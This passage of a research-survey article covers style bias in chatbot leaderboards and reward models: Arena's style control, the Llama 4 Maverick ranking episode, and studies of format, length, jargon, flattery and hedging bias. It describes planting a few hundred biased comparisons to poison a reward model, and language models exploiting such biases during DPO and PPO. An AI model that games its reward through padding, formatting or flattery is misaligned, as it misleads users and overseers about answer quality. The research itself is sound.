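Chen and colleagues also calculated how often answers in each tone beat answers in every other tone. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and like the result. These raw percentages also reflect which models write in which tone. If the strongest models happen to be cheerful, cheerful answers will win more often even if no voter cares about tone.

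Controlling for style and sentiment together lowered the ranks of models with strong stylistic and emotional appeal, such as xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote more soberly, rose noticeably.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick caused a controversy because the version that competed on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was not the model whose weights Meta had released. In a statement published on April 8 and reproduced by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what Arena expects from developers.

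Arena released the results of more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that the experimental version ranked second and the downloadable version 32nd. He thinks Meta had tuned the experimental version to write very long answers full of emojis.

The gap of 30 places can't be attributed to style alone. The two versions came from the same family, but Meta trained them differently, and their answers may have differed in content as well as in length and tone. The episode does show that a developer can raise a model's rank considerably by training it specifically for what Arena's visitors like, and that the resulting rank may be a poor guide to the model people can use.

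Style control only partly protects against this. It removes the average effect of the features included in the regression, so a model that wins votes in some other way, such as through humor or flattery, keeps them. Rules about which models may compete address the problem more directly. Arena said in its statement that it was updating its leaderboard policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. In September 2025 it also began marking the score of a model it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes.

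*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a broader criticism that academics and researchers at Cohere and other organizations published at the end of April 2025. One objection was that large developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. The highest of several noisy scores is likely to be too high by luck. Arena replied that this effect is small, about 11 Elo points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a vote share of 51.6%, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

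The reply addresses scores inflated by luck, but private testing can also show a developer which style wins votes. A version chosen for its style is more popular with visitors, so further votes would confirm its high score instead of lowering it. The experimental Maverick was evidently such a version.

### Style control as the default

LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024 alongside the ordinary ranking and planned to extend it to every category. By the following year it had become the standard for text. Arena's changelog, which begins on July 14, 2025, does not record the switch, so it probably happened earlier. According to an entry of August 26, 2025, the web search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affects votes differently in search than in chat. This exception makes sense only if other leaderboards already used style control.

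Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, according to its public dataset of past rankings. The leaderboards for web development, images and video have only one version. A 2026 discussion on the dataset's page, *Text style control is out of sync*, suggests that the text ranking on the website is still the style-controlled one. In it, the user andreferretti noted that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the dataset, and a member of Arena's staff updated the dataset.

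LMArena analyzed votes from April to July 2025 and found that the style coefficients changed little, although the site introduced a new interface in May.

In May 2026 Arena used the same technique for two biases unrelated to style. It had begun to turn 10% of the private chats on its site into battles, and in these battles, visitors favored the answer on the left. They also favored models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regressions for text, vision, search and documents. A developer's models may continue one another's conversations better, so here too the regression may remove some real quality along with the bias.

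Style control adjusts the ranking but does not change the votes. In 2025 LMArena released 140,000 conversations with the voters' choices, and each entry records the winner and the token and formatting counts of both answers. A reward model trained on the choices without these counts will also learn the voters' preference for length, even though the public ranking corrects for it.

### A second leaderboard with different controls

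Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, started a competing leaderboard in September 2025, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Users of the company's chat application are sometimes asked to compare the model they are talking to with a randomly selected rival. They can decline, but only before they see the answers. After they vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer.

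Showdown's users also favored long answers. An answer that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The rates don't add up to 100% because some comparisons end in a tie. These raw win rates include any advantage that wordy models have for other reasons.

Like Arena, Scale AI adds style features to a Bradley-Terry regression. It uses three: the difference in tokens, the difference in the number of Markdown elements and the difference in loading time. Its report describes the features as plain differences, without dividing by the total, which changes how it treats long answers:

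| Lengths of the two answers | Arena's ratio | Showdown's difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 tokens | 0.33 | 20 |
| 520 and 500 tokens | 0.02 | 20 |
| 600 and 300 tokens | 0.33 | 300 |
| 2,300 and 2,000 tokens | 0.07 | 300 |

Arena's version seems closer to how people read, since 300 extra tokens are much easier to notice in a short answer than in a very long one. Neither company has published a test of which version predicts votes better.

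The adjustments changed Showdown's ranking as follows:

| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
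| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 gained four places from the control for Markdown, because its answers often had no formatting. Scale AI showed those answers unchanged and did not instruct the model to use Markdown.

Unexpectedly, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a long wait with careful thought, but warns that factors it did not measure could also explain the pattern. One obvious candidate is reasoning before answering, which takes time and, in Scale AI's own data on Claude models, improves answers to difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons this way, from second place to seventh. If the reasoning causes both the delay and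 the better answers, that correction underrates the model.

Showdown's participants differ from Arena's visitors, which makes their agreement about length more convincing. Most Showdown participants are casual users, with about 60% taking part in three comparisons or fewer. Only 12.4% of their prompts concern coding, compared with about 26% on Arena in mid-2025. But they are not typical of the general public, since Scale AI puts 88.6% of them in categories that require at least some college education, and their median age is 31.

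Scale AI and Arena also try to protect their rankings differently. Scale AI lists only publicly available models, which would have excluded the experimental Maverick. It promises not to share the votes behind its ranking with outsiders, so developers can't train on them. But this also prevents other researchers from checking its style coefficients, while they can check Arena's with the data it has released.

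### The missing experiment

LMSYS acknowledges that the main weakness of its method is that the analysis is observational. Arena pairs models at random, but it does not randomize the length of their answers, which may depend on how much there is to say. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Style control then attributes votes for the better answer to its length. Short answers pose a similar problem if many of them are refusals, because visitors who want an answer will vote against a refusal however long it is.

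The coefficient of 0.249 therefore reflects both length bias and a preference for good qualities that accompany length. As with AlpacaEval's length control, models that write long answers because they are thorough lose credit along with models that pad. Sentiment control has the same limitation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because positive answers may also be better answers.

Part of the length effect is probably a real bias. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them recognize correct answers. But their participants judged single answers in a controlled study, so the result can't show how much of Arena's length coefficient comes from this bias.

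LMSYS proposed randomized trials to measure how length, Markdown and other features affect votes. For example, Arena could show an answer to a random half of visitors and a padded version to the other half, then compare how often each version beats the same opponent. Any difference beyond chance would come from the padding.

Arena does not appear to have published any trials of this kind. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues still described their analysis as observational. The version of Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's 2024 article *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* on Arena's current website still lists the trials as future work, and the changelog mentions none up to October 26, 2026.

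## Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length, because a researcher can delete the bold marks or bullets from an answer without changing its words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used such edits to measure how strongly GPT-4 and several reward models favor formatting. They then deliberately gave a reward model a preference for bold text and lists, and traced how that preference carried over to language models trained on the reward model's scores.

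### Formatting in winning and losing answers

Before editing any answers, the researchers counted how often winning and losing answers contained each feature in four collections of preference data. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judged its comparisons. GPT-4 judged those from AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 prompts with four model answers each. RLHFlow combines several public datasets with different kinds of judges. Each cell gives the percentage of winning answers that contained the feature, then the percentage of losing answers that did.

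| Collection | Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 7.6 / 4.5 | 38.8 / 31.7 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.08 |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.58 / 1.32 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 3.17 / 2.32 |
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 2.4 / 1.7 | 15.0 / 10.8 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.15 / 1.89 |

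Winning answers had more bold text and more lists in every dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favor these features, GPT-4 usually more strongly, and that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links while people do not. The counts only partly support this. On Arena, AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, winning answers contained lists about 1.23 times as often as losing ones, so by this measure GPT-4 favored lists no more than Arena's visitors did. Arena's winners also contained slightly more emojis than its losers, a wider gap than in UltraFeedback. However, fewer than 1% of Arena answers contained an emoji, so this is weak evidence for or against a difference between people and GPT-4.

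The large gap for bold text on AlpacaEval may not be entirely due to bias. If the benchmark's baseline model uses more bold text than the weaker models it usually beats, the winning responses will contain more bold text even if the judge ignores formatting.

### The same answer with and without formatting

To remove this ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues collected answers to Arena prompts from seven small open chat models. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs by selecting answers that had the feature and deleting only that feature. If each tie counts as half a win, a judge with no preference would choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

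| Judge | Type | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 87.25 |
| Skywork-Critic | LLM judge | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 75 |
| Pairwise model | Compares two answers at once | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.75 |
| FsfairX | Reward model | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | Reward model | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 62 |
| ArmoRM | Reward model with several scores | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 27 |
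| Zephyr | Language model trained with DPO | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 58 |

(Two of the figures for lists are uncertain. The paper's own breakdown into wins, ties and losses implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr.)

Six of the seven judges strongly preferred bold text, but preferences on emojis varied across the judges. The reward model FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15% of the time. Its training data, the RLHFlow collection, had slightly more emojis in losing answers than in winning ones, and the model seems to have learned and exaggerated this difference.

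OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers fine-tuned to remove several biases, though not format bias. It preferred bold text less strongly than FsfairX did, but preferred lists more strongly. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, was neutral on lists but chose bold text 98% of the time.

The percentages measure how often a judge prefers one version, not how strongly. GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs ties, but chose the plain version in only 2.5%. A reward model almost never produces a tie, so FsfairX's 95.5% could come from large score differences or from tiny ones, which would have less effect on PPO training.

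Zhang and colleagues also found cases where bold text reversed GPT-4's preference. In one, two answers correctly calculated that a 60-meter building casts a shadow of about 148.5 meters when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred the answer with more formal notation, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold. Since both answers were right, this example doesn't show that formatting can outweigh an error, which benchmarks such as RM-Bench test more directly.

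People did not judge any of the edited pairs, so it is unclear how far GPT-4's 89.5% preference for bold text differs from what human readers would choose.

### A few hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a format bias. They took 71,600 UltraFeedback comparisons in which GPT-4 had scored the two answers more than one point apart, and deleted every comparison that contained the feature under study. They then added a small number of comparisons in which the two answers were identical except that the winner had the feature. They trained reward models on this mixture and tested each one on the 200 edited pairs.

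| Planted comparisons, share of data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to all 71,600 comparisons, 0.14% is about 100 comparisons and 0.70% is about 500. About 100 comparisons would then have been enough to turn an even split on lists into a preference of more than 70%.

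The design helps explain why so few planted comparisons were enough. Unlike the answers in an ordinary comparison, those in a planted one differ only in the list, so the reward model can fit the label only by scoring lists higher. The researchers had also deleted every other comparison containing the feature, so the planted ones were the only evidence about lists, despite being under 1% of the data. They also came from the same editing process as the test pairs, which makes the bias easy to detect.

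Ordinary data had a similar effect without any planted examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback comparisons and left the formatted answers in, it chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

### From the reward model to the answers

Best-of-n sampling was the simplest test of whether a language model's answers would take on the bias. The researchers sampled n answers to each prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and kept the one that a reward model with both planted preferences scored highest. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares rose even with the reward model trained without formatted answers.

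The training experiments started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely wrote bold text. In offline DPO, this SFT model answered 60,000 prompts, the biased reward model ranked the answers, and the language model trained once on the results. In iterative (online) DPO, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest model wrote the answers for each round. PPO also trains on the model's own fresh answers. The table gives the share of answers with each format and the scores on AlpacaEval (length-controlled), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The last two models in the table come from earlier projects that started from the same SFT model and used no planted comparisons.

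| Model | Bold text | Lists | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 | 64.0 |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 | 67.7 |

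All the methods used the same number of reward model judgments, but iterative DPO produced six times as much bold text as offline DPO. After its first round of 20,000 prompts, iterative DPO had about as much format bias as offline DPO had after 60,000, so training on more answers from the same starting model added little bias. The later rounds of iterative DPO, which used answers from a model whose formatting had already shifted, added much more.

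The odds of bold text rose about 12-fold in offline DPO and about 100-fold over the three rounds of iterative DPO. The formula for the ideal trained model suggests why. The penalty for moving away from the SFT model limits how far a rare trait can spread, but in iterative DPO the researchers replaced the reference model in every round, so the penalty applied only to the distance from the previous round's model.

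The experiment did not include a run of iterative DPO with an unbiased reward model, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the planted comparisons. RLHFlow's model used more bold text than any of the deliberately biased models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that optimization exploits format because a language model can change its format much more easily than it can improve the quality of its answers. The SFT model can already write lists, and adding one raises the score on almost any prompt, whereas correcting a mistake about tax law does nothing for a question about cooking. On this view, the model will overuse lists even if people truly like them, as long as the reward includes that preference and nothing restrains it.

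The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Formatting changed far more than the scores for mathematics and programming, but those scores measure skills that training on general chat requests may not improve much. The AlpacaEval score rose from 10.2% to 20.7% in the first round of iterative DPO, so formatting did not clearly change before judged quality did. Part of that gain may come from format bias, since AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 as its judge and corrects only for length.

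### Removing the preference for formatting

Removing every comparison with bold text or lists from the UltraFeedback training data discarded 57% of it. The resulting reward model was nearly neutral toward formatting, at 49.0% for bold text and 52.5% for lists, but its accuracy on the difficult chat comparisons of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Zhang and colleagues did better by adapting a technique for length bias, in which the reward model produces two scores and training pushes the formatting signal into one of them. Bold text was so rare that many training batches contained none, so the correlation the method relies on was unstable. They solved this by grouping together the comparisons that contained formatting and skipping the correction for the rest. The reward model then chose bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0% of the time, and was 72.8%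 accurate on the difficult chat comparisons. When they used a corrected reward model to rank chatbots, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places and Llama 3 70B fell three.

### Why several reward models share a bias

Another way to make a reward harder to exploit is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, for example by averaging them. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, averaging reduces errors that differ between the models but leaves any error they all share.

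Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several sampled answers. Training a language model against one reward model often failed to raise the language model's score from another reward model trained on the same data, so the reward models made different errors. Ensembles worked better than single models, especially when their members started from separately pretrained language models instead of differing only in the random seed for the final training stage. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

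Zhang and colleagues' comparison of judges suggests that averaging the scores of several reward models could reduce bias about emojis, since some models favored emojis and others penalized them. Averaging would do little about bold text, which nearly all of the models favored. This is an inference, as nobody combined those models. Later researchers have looked for more varied ensembles and more efficient ways to combine them. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including averaging the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions.

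### One feature at a time

Zhang and colleagues had no human judgments of their edited pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected such judgments in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which studied length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, for instance by making it longer without changing anything else. It then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of using the original, so that any traces of rewriting would be in both versions. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, the judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

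They tested four reward models, all trained on the same public dataset of 80,000 comparisons, and three LLM judges. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs on average, but this rate varied widely across the five features.

| Feature | Reward models chose the edited answer | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
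| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Flattery | Less often than people | About half the time |

When the extra words were meant to add nothing, people chose the longer answer in only about 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. Raters in earlier studies had often preferred longer answers, but those answers could contain more information. The reward models did not distinguish between padding and added information.

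Jargon shows how such a gap can arise. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of comparisons where only one answer had it. Jargon in real answers often comes with expertise, so a slight preference for it is reasonable. In the edited pairs, where jargon was the only difference, people preferred the answer without it about four times out of five, but the reward models showed almost no preference.

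The LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and they disagreed with people most about length and vagueness.

The human judgments are noisy, particularly on length and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when three raters were unanimous and two thirds when they split two to one, so raters choosing at random would average 75%. The actual raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery, compared with 80.7% on structure and 85.7% on vagueness. The majority's overall dislike of padding is still too strong to be due to chance, but the majority vote on a single pair is a poor standard for judging a reward model.

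### Training on edited losers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation. They selected comparisons from the original training data in which neither answer had the feature, and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the original winner, so the new comparisons trained the reward model not to favor an answer just for having the feature. Each correction used 500 to 1,000 such comparisons.

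Across the five features, the average gap between how often reward models and people chose the edited answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and the average rate of conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Reward models' choice of the edited answer | Conflict with the human majority |
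|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The correction clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the padded answer less often, but their agreement with people on individual pairs barely increased. Two judges can choose the longer answer equally often but in different pairs, and noise in the human majority votes would also hide an improvement.

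Training probably overcorrected for structure. The reward models initially chose the structured answer about as often as people did, and training moved them about ten points away from the human rate. The method always adds the feature to the rejected answer, so it pushes the models in the same direction whether or not people like the feature. The changes for structure and flattery are small enough to be due to chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increased disagreement with human preferences to overcorrection.

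### Styles that win in one dataset and lose in another

Zhang et al. and Bharadwaj et al. chose in advance which features to test, whereas Movva, Milli et al. (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an algorithm to find them. For each comparison, Movva, Milli et al. computed the difference between numerical representations of the two answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each input using a few features from a fixed set, reduced these differences to 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any one comparison. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

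They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. Structured formatting and direct, relevant answers were the only two kinds of feature that predicted winning across the datasets. On Arena, Markdown formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about people's values, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points.

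Different controls may partly explain why the Arena figure seems to conflict with the small Markdown coefficients that LMSYS found. LMSYS's regression also accounted for the strength of each model, while Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. If stronger models use more formatting, part of the 19 points reflects their better answers. Differences in model strength can't explain the Community Alignment result, because a single language model wrote all the answers there.

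The effects of tone were much less consistent. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal style with jokes, exclamations and emojis, but the same style had the largest negative effect in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. Definitive, unqualified answers raised the win rate by 8 points on Reddit, while asserting definitive opinions instead of staying neutral lowered it by 8 points in PRISM.

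Developers often combine several such datasets to train one reward model. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways, because standard RLHF doesn't represent disagreement between raters.

They acknowledge that the effects they report are correlations, but point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the raters' choice.

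### When readers are right to prefer structure

A preference for formatting may be justified, since headings and numbered steps can make an answer easier to use. Two findings support this view: people and reward models agreed on structure in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, and the preference was consistent across Movva and colleagues' datasets. If so, making a reward model neutral about lists would remove something that readers value.

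Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their raters to pay close attention to "content and formatting", which may have encouraged them to reward formatting. Their questions on structure were all one sentence long, and such questions often suit a list. A reward model may learn a preference for lists that is right for these questions and also apply it where a list is unhelpful, such as in reply to a request for advice after a bereavement. None of these studies measured whether formatting helped people understand or use an answer.

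Annotators in Community Alignment also differed more over paragraphs versus bullet points than over any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs, although the average preference was strongly for lists. Fitting a separate formatting preference for each frequent annotator made predictions of that person's choices slightly but significantly more accurate. With 16 of an annotator's conversations to learn from, the AUC rose by 1.1%.

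## Reward models tested with correctness held fixed

A reward model that prefers the better formatted of two equally good answers may only reflect readers' taste, but preferring a better-formatted wrong answer over a correct one is clearly a mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark from such cases, and later researchers used the same idea to test length and hedging separately.

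### A subtle error with better formatting

RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts in general chat, math, programming and safety. Each comes with a correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote both for most prompts, so a reward model can't pick the correct answer by recognizing the style of a stronger model. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For math and programming, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

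They then put every answer into three styles: detailed with Markdown, detailed in plain text, and a short summary. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

- Easy: the correct answer is longer or more formatted.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer is longer or more formatted.

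A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three. In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a wrong version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. With that score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a reader would choose the wrong answer over the correct one about 54% of the time.

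The table gives accuracy in percent. The first five rows come from Liu and colleagues' 2024 test. The other rows belong to a series described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and their Llama scores are as reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 88.4 | 66.5 | 33.1 |
| FsfairX | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
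| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Same, 40 million comparisons | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The third model had the highest average in 2024, yet it chose the wrong answer more often than the right one when the wrong answer had the better style. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in math and 30.7% in programming, presumably because errors there are difficult to spot and style has more influence on the comparisons. Nvidia's Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only in safety.

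By 2025 the best reward models had nearly closed the gap. Better data probably explain much of this. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a reward model on an older Skywork dataset, and the model scored only 42.4% on the hard split. Its base model was also different, so the data may not be the whole explanation. Published scores for the same model vary, so small differences between models mean little. InternLM2-20B scored 50.7% on the hard split in Liu and colleagues' table and 62.8% in *Open Rubric System* (2026).

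A model can score well on hard comparisons by favoring plain answers, even if it judges correctness poorly. SOLAR, an ordinary chat model used as a judge, did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it leaned toward plain answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing bias corrections consistently raised hard scores and lowered easy ones. A shift in preference toward plain answers would produce this pattern even if the model got no better at finding errors.

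How well RM-Bench predicts training results is uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the language models trained with them using PPO. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the language models' performance on math, programming and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. However, the RM-Bench correlation had a p-value of 0.07, so it could still be due to chance.

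### Math answers at two lengths

RM-Bench varies length and formatting together. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolated length in *One Bias After Another*. They used GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because a solution can grow much longer while its answer stays correct.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one wrong solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The researchers then asked the same model to rewrite each correct solution at two or three times the length, with more explanation and the same answer. The rewrites averaged 477 words. Each reward model compared the wrong solution with the original correct one, and then with the longer rewrite. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

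Four of the five reward models were recent, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), a nonprofit. The fifth, released in 2023 by the open-source project OpenAssistant, is built on DeBERTa, an older type of language model that classifies text instead of writing it.

| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the verbose correct answer | Difference in points |
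|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa scored 83.7% when the correct solution was the verbose one, but it could not tell right from wrong when the two solutions had similar lengths. It would very likely have chosen a verbose wrong solution just as readily, although the test contained none. The newer models had the opposite bias, against verbose solutions. AllenAI's model usually chose the correct solution, but its accuracy fell close to chance when that solution was padded.

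Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the training data, which the newer models' developers curated to remove the preference for wordier answers. Such balancing can easily overshoot. Suppose longer answers usually contain more useful information, and developers discard comparisons until the longer answer wins exactly half the time. A reward model that scores useful information positively must then penalize length to fit the even split. Singhal and colleagues similarly found a slightly negative correlation between length and reward with their balanced WebGPT data.

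Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same model with and without the curation. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, but their losses ranged from 7.5 to 13.9 points, so the base model must matter too. Llama may also have introduced errors into the working when it lengthened the solutions, and a reward model would have been right to penalize those errors.

The reversal did not extend to ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. The four newer models still gave longer answers higher scores there, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to many different prompts. Among 64 answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the newer models' correlations were close to zero, ranging from −0.06 to 0.13.

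The newer models seem to penalize padding. The concise solutions were already complete, so the extra 300 words mostly repeated them. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study also disliked padding, so a reward model that ranks the concise version above the verbose one matches their preference. But the penalty is too large, because it lets a wrong solution outscore a correct, padded one.

### Answers that begin with a hedge

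Fein and colleagues tested hedging on multiple-choice questions from four sources, including GSM8K and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The direct version of an answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that is good at the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

score(correct, direct) ≥ score(correct, hedged) ≥ score(wrong, hedged) ≥ score(wrong, direct)

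A hedge should therefore lower the score of a correct answer, if anything, and raise that of a wrong one.

| Reward model | Chose hedged wrong over direct wrong (MMLU) | Chose hedged correct over direct wrong (MMLU) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged (points, all sources) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37.6% | 46.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2.9% | 30.9% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6.1% | 55.6% | 23.1 |
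| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28.3% | 56.8% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2.4% | 46.3% | 27.1 |

All five reward models favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, with one exception among the 20 combinations of model and source. AllenAI's model chose the hedged answer 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. On MMLU, three of the five models chose a direct wrong answer over a hedged correct one more than half the time.

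Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Fein and colleagues write this as a percentage, but their figures for the individual models show that it is a difference in points. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, perhaps only because it was already low.

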